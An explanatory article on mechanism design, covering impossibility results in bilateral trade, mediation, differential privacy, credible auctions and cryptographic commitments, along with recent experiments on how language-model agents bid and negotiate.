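The revelation principle, which economists developed in the 1970s, shows that whatever a procedure achieves in equilibrium, even one with several rounds of offers, can also be achieved by an honest procedure, meaning one that gives participants no reason to lie. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. A coordinator can ask everyone for their true limits and then play those strategies for them. If the buyer reports her true limit of 900, the coordinator works out the lower figure she would have reported in the original procedure and uses that. She gains nothing by lying to this coordinator,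 because a lie only makes it play a strategy that she could have chosen herself and didn't want. The designer therefore has to search only among honest procedures.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this principle to prove that no coordinator can arrange every worthwhile trade between one buyer and one seller. They assume that each side knows its own limit but only the probabilities of the other's, that the two limits are independent, and that their possible ranges are continuous and overlap. No procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

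- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The coordinator puts in no money of its own.
- The two trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's.

The coordinator loses money if it makes honesty the best choice for both sides. It can do this for the buyer by charging her the lowest limit she could have reported and still got the item, which is the seller's 700. Her report then affects whether she buys but not what she pays. For the same reason, the coordinator has to pay the seller the buyer's 900. Each side gains 200, and the coordinator loses 200. If both limits are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, it loses an average of 167 per pair, as much as all the trades are worth. It can't recover this through an entry fee, because a buyer with a limit of 0 never trades and would refuse to pay, and a fee that rose with the reported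 limit would give buyers a new reason to lie.

The theorem applies whether the coordinator is a human mediator, a sealed language model or a cryptographic protocol, but only when its conditions hold. They fail if an outside sponsor pays the subsidy. They also fail if everyone knows that buyers' limits are above 800 and sellers' are below 750, because a fixed price of 775 then always works. In a large market, such as the sugar-beet auction with its 1,229 bidders, one person can barely move the price and so gains little by lying.

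Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, worked out what happens under the midpoint rule when both sides misreport as much as it pays them to. With limits between 0 and 1,000, a buyer with limit v and a seller with limit c report

buyer: ⅔v + 83⅓  seller: ⅔c + 250

The buyer with a limit of 900 therefore reports 683. Sellers' reports are spread evenly between 250 and 917, so if she raised hers by 1, she would gain some deals at a price of about 683, each worth 217 to her. She would also pay half a unit more in every deal with a seller who reports between 250 and 683. That range is 433 wide, and half of it is also about 217, so the gain and the loss cancel and she has no reason to change her report.

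The seller with a limit of 700 reports 717, so these two don't trade. In this equilibrium, which is one of several, a deal requires the buyer's limit to exceed the seller's by at least 250, a quarter of the range. 50% of all pairs could trade profitably, but only 28% of all pairs do. The missed deals are the least valuable ones, so the pairs still get 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average in this case.

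A fixed price of 500 would make honest reporting the best choice whatever the other side reported, but it would produce only 75% of the possible gains. A broker could choose such a price from data on earlier trades, and *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) designs methods for learning trading rules under differential privacy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest negotiating agents left some gains unrealized, and cites the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem as context.

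### When people tell a mediator no more than each other

A mediator who only carries information faces a similar obstacle. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, analyze two countries disputing territory worth 1. Suppose the first country would win a war 40% of the time, and fighting would cost it 0.1. Fighting would cost the second country either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. The first country makes a single demand, and the second accepts it or fights.

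The second country expects 0.5 from a war if its costs are low and 0.1 if they are high. It would therefore accept a demand for 0.5 in either case, but would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its costs are high. Demanding 0.9 gives the first country 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.3 otherwise, an average of 0.6, so it makes the larger demand and risks war.

A country with low war costs would like to say so and avoid the war. But a country with high costs would say the same thing to get a smaller demand, so the country making the demand can't believe either one. A mediator who passes on what it hears gives the country reporting its costs the same reason to lie, while a mediator who reveals nothing removes that reason but can't influence the demand. Fey and Ramsay prove that if settlements are voluntary and the mediator knows only what the parties tell it, mediation can't produce any outcome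 that direct talks couldn't. They also reanalyzed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed on information, with no independent source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

Their result concerns uncertainty about an opponent's costs, resolve or valuation of the prize. Uncertainty about military strength is different, because one side's strength also affects what the other can expect from a war. Myerson showed that a mediator can help in that case by learning both sides' strength in confidence and recommending settlements that leave each side unsure of the other's strength. The sides then accept settlements they might reject if they knew more.

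Yang and Nyarko's coordinator also relied only on what people told it, but it asked about contract terms after the price was settled, when neither side had much reason to lie.

### Why small influence makes lying nearly pointless

When McSherry and Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism, they also pointed out that differential privacy limits what a liar can gain. The factor e^ε that limits one report's effect on the probability of any result also limits its effect on the person's expected benefit:

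E[benefit from lying] ≤ e^ε · E[benefit from honesty]

Differential privacy limits how much a person can expect to gain by lying, provided no result leaves them worse off than staying away. Suppose a company sells software licences to a thousand customers at a single price, which it chooses by applying the exponential mechanism to the most each customer says they would pay. Customers can decline to buy, so no price leaves them worse off. At ε = 0.1, a customer who expects to gain 30 by being honest can expect at most 33.2 from any other report. If two customers plan their lies together, that maximum rises to 36.6.

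The weakness is that the inequality applies equally to all reports. A customer who types in a random number can expect at least 27.1, so she also loses little by being careless. Anyone who finds it tedious to work out their limit, or has a small outside reason to hide it, might as well send a random number, and if enough people do so, the price will suit nobody.

A strategy-proof rule gives participants a stronger reason to be honest, because none of them can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the item at 10 but bids 8 pays no less when she wins, and she loses the item if a rival bids 9. If she bids 12 instead, she wins additional auctions only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and she then pays more than the item is worth to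 her.

In 2012, Kobbi Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed combining the two ideas by having the coordinator usually use the differentially private rule but occasionally switch, at random, to one that penalizes lying. For example, the software company could offer a customer a random price and hold her to her reported limit. If she had reported too low a limit, she would sometimes miss out on a licence at a price she would have accepted. This doesn't help a single buyer and seller, because differential privacy would make their price nearly useless.

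### A coordinator that invents a bid

Bidders in a second-price auction have to trust whoever applies the rule. If the bids are 10 and 5, the winner should pay 5, but a coordinator that hides all bids can claim the second-highest bid was 9 and charge the winner 9. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this a safe deviation because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his mailed bids, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

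The midpoint rule has the same flaw. A coordinator can tell the buyer that the price is 850 and the seller that it is 750, then keep the difference. Each will conclude that the other's limit was 800.

An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't expect to gain from any safe deviation. Akbarpour and Li prove that, when bidders' values are independent, no auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue and charges only the winner can have all three properties in the table.

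| Auction | One sealed round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the winner pays their own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A strategy-proof auction, in which bidders do best by bidding their true values, has to base the winner's payment on other people's bids. An auctioneer who knows every bid can therefore exaggerate the one that sets the price. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid and would notice an overcharge, but she has a reason to bid less than her true value.

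In an ascending auction, the auctioneer doesn't know how high the remaining bidder would go. Suppose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and the minimum price is 5. If the last rival drops out at 6, the auctioneer can sell for 6 with certainty. Using a fake bid to push the price to 7 would bring in less, 5.25 on average, because the remaining bidder would accept that price only three times in four.

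Sellers may have other ways to cheat. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), a seller with private information can manipulate an auction's timing and minimum price, and the ascending auction is the only standard credible format that remains credible when the seller can do so.

### Checking a computation that nobody can see

Cryptography can get around the trilemma by binding the coordinator to the inputs before it knows them. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. In a widely used scheme, a participant who wants to commit to a number x draws a random number r and publishes

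C = gˣ · hʳ

where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic uses a large prime modulus. C reveals nothing about x, because every possible x fits some r. But the participant can't later claim to have committed to a different number, since finding another pair that gives the same C is infeasible.

The five colleagues could use commitments to check the total. Each publishes a commitment to their salary and privately gives the coordinator the salary and the random number used in the commitment. Multiplying the five commitments adds the exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the salaries. The coordinator announces 350 and the sum of the five random numbers, and anyone can check that they match the product. The coordinator can no longer announce a false average, and the check doesn't reveal any individual salary.

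Auctions need more than commitments to stop the auctioneer from cheating. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) starts with a simple version in which bidders first commit to their bids and then reveal them, and the auctioneer forwards every message to all bidders. The auctioneer can't invent a bid after seeing the real ones, but it can commit to fake bids of 6, 9 and 12 in advance. If the real bids turn out to be 10 and 5, it reveals the 6 and the 9 and pretends that the bidder who committed to 12 has disappeared. This raises the price, which is the second-highest bid, from 5 to 9.

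Ferreira and Weinberg's solution is to charge a fine for every unrevealed bid and give the money to the winner. In this example, any fine above 4 would wipe out the auctioneer's profit. They prove that a large enough fine makes the auction credible if very high values are sufficiently rare, roughly no more common than under an exponential distribution. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) extends the approach to many more distributions.

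The price of this check is that every bidder sees every revealed bid. Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm the result without showing anyone the bids. Suppose the coordinator wants to prove that a commitment C hides the number 0, which means that C = hʳ for some r that it knows:

1. It draws a random number k and publishes t = hᵏ.
2. The checker replies with a random number e.
3. The coordinator returns s = k + e·r.
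4. The checker confirms that hˢ = t · Cᵉ.

A coordinator that didn't know such an r could prepare a correct answer for only one value of e, so it would almost certainly fail. The answer doesn't reveal r because k masks it. Anyone could also fake a convincing record without knowing r, by choosing s and e first and then calculating t from them. Cryptographers use this test, called simulation, to define privacy.

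The coordinator can use this to prove that 5 was the second-highest bid. Dividing the commitment of the bidder who bid 5 by g⁵ leaves a commitment to 0. Dividing the winner's commitment by g⁵ leaves a commitment to the difference between her bid and the price. To show that this difference is not negative, the coordinator commits to each of its binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1, as in a range check. It does the same for the difference between the price and each of the other losing bids. Everyone then knows that the winner bid at least 5, but not how much more.

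These proofs don't detect fake bidders who committed in time, so the auction still needs the fines. They also don't stop a coordinator from leaking what it knows. A language model's calculations are much harder to prove this way, so participants may have to rely on attestation instead.

### Learning only what the outcome requires

A coordinator can't leak or misuse information it never learned. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) cites a lawsuit in which Texas accused Google of using advertisers' true bids to set each advertiser's later minimum prices. The paper studies which rules a coordinator can carry out by questioning participants one at a time, while learning only what it needs to determine the outcome. It counts a violation whenever the coordinator can distinguish between two possible inputs from a participant that would have led to the same outcome, given everyone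 else's inputs.

A descending auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, passes this test. The coordinator learns only the winner's bid, which is the price, and that everyone else would have paid less. Letting people choose in turn from the remaining options also passes, because each person gets what they choose.

Even a yes-or-no trade at a fixed price can reveal more than the coordinator needs to know. Suppose the coordinator asks the buyer whether she would pay 800 and she says yes. If the seller then refuses, the coordinator has learned what she was willing to pay even though her answer made no difference. If it asks the seller first, he bears the same risk. Haupt and Hitzig trace such privacy violations to situations in which several people together could change the outcome but none of them could alone.

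The second-price auction fails for this reason with three or more bidders. Suppose one bidder would pay 10 and two others would each pay 6. The price would fall only if both of them bid 4 instead. The coordinator has to ask one of the two first, and that bidder's answer may turn out to be unnecessary.

A designer can still choose whose privacy to protect. In Haupt and Hitzig's ascending-join auction, only two bidders compete at a time, and when one drops out, another can join at the current price. Suppose four bidders, in order, would pay at most 3, 6, 10 and 4. The first drops out at 3 and the second at 6. The fourth then declines to join at 6, so the coordinator never learns that his limit was 4. An ordinary ascending auction would have revealed it. In both auctions, the coordinator learns only that the winner's limit is above 6, not what it is.

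Protecting people from the coordinator can expose them to each other. In *Private From Whom?*, Gao and Tang (2025) prove that in a broad class of auctions where the auctioneer talks to each bidder separately, bidders can learn less only if the auctioneer learns more. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the auctioneer sees every bid, but the losers learn little. In a descending auction, the auctioneer learns less, but the losers learn the sale price.

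Haupt and Hitzig acknowledge that a trusted third party or secure multiparty computation would remove every privacy violation. They consider one-at-a-time questions useful because people can understand them. A participant only has to remember what she said to know what the coordinator has learned about her.

### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

Some mediators are useful because they tell each side something different. Suppose Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can yield or keep going. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, they crash and both get 0. A mediator can pick at random among the three outcomes without a crash and privately tell each driver what to do. If Alice hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to yield or keep going, so she gets 2.5 on average whether she obeys or not. If she hears "keep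 going", she knows that Bob will yield. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and if both follow the advice, they average 3.33 each. Without a mediator, the best they can do by choosing independently and on equal terms is 2.5.

In 2000, Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed that two players can replace such a mediator with cryptography:

1. Alice shuffles the three pairs of instructions, encrypts every instruction with her own key and sends them to Bob.
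2. Bob picks one pair, re-encrypts it so that Alice can't recognize it, and adds a random mask to his own instruction.
3. Alice decrypts the pair. She reads her instruction, but his is masked, so she sends it back.
4. Bob removes the mask and reads his.

Zero-knowledge proofs keep Alice and Bob to the steps of the protocol. Alice learns her instruction first and could then quit, but Bob can punish her by keeping going, which limits her payoff to at most 1.

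The protocol works if neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption and if the threat of punishment is believable. In other games, punishing a quitter may also hurt the punisher, so the quitter may not believe the threat. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players don't need cryptography and can rely on conversation alone. If the mediator also needs private inputs, the players can use secure multiparty computation.

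Protocols that rely on an honest majority have another weakness online. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that an auctioneer can create thousands of fake bidders, so most apparent participants may be dishonest even if every real one is honest. Colleagues who know each other can rule this out, but an open marketplace needs a way to verify identities.

### How language-model agents report

Theory predicts what participants do if they understand their own interests. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether language-model agents understand theirs. Three agents bid for an item in a second-price auction, each with a private value between $0 and $49. The researchers then ran an ascending auction with the same rules for who wins and what they pay. The table shows the average difference between bid and true value for four older models.

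| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Many of these agents wrote that they would bid slightly below their value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. In the ascending auction, they only had to decide at each price whether to stay, so they made smaller mistakes. With sealed bids, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when the agents were told that their bid decided whether they won, not what they paid. Asking them to think about their opponents increased the error.

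Newer models bid almost exactly their value, with an average error of 3 cents, but an unfamiliar description of the rules could still mislead at least one of them. When Zhu and colleagues described the second-highest bid as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often formally derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead, which is two-thirds of the bidder's value when there are three bidders. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

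Checking only whether the right bidder won an auction can miss inaccurate bids. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small Llama models. The bidder with the highest value won all 60. One model's winning bid equaled its true value of 90 every time, while the other's did so only once and ranged from 75 to 100.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that in matching markets, where participants submit rankings, LLM agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. However, one strategy-proof procedure, which guarantees that participants can't gain by misreporting, didn't always lead to more truthful reports than a procedure without that guarantee, so the agents' honesty doesn't seem to come only from the incentives.

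Bargaining gives participants more opportunity to act strategically. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer with private information about demand. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to delay. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. A coordinator that serves weaker agents would therefore need to check each deal against the participant's own limit.

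Liang and Xu also found that the patience written into the agents' instructions had by far the largest effect on how the two sides split the gains. A company can tell its agent to act more patient than the company is, so an agent that faithfully follows its instructions may still misrepresent its owner.

### Agents that write their own rules

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a short project on whether agents can design, negotiate and follow rules that make cooperation safe. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an undated interview, Marro says that the team's agents negotiated useful contracts and enforced them as smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out their terms automatically. Marro describes groups of up to 1,000 agents and complete protocols for working together as next steps, so the demonstrated result is closer to contract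 drafting than to general mechanism design.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested agents that wrote contracts in forms ranging from ordinary prose to formal language. The agents performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. Many situations where people want a coordinator are unequal in this way, such as when a buyer with a deadline faces a seller who can wait.

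A smart contract can enforce a payment or a deposit, but it can't verify that a reported limit of 760 is true. On a public blockchain, everyone can read what participants submit, so agents that want to keep their limits private have to add commitments or encryption. If a buyer and a seller let their agents write the pricing rule, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem still applies, so even the best rule the agents could find would leave some worthwhile deals undone.
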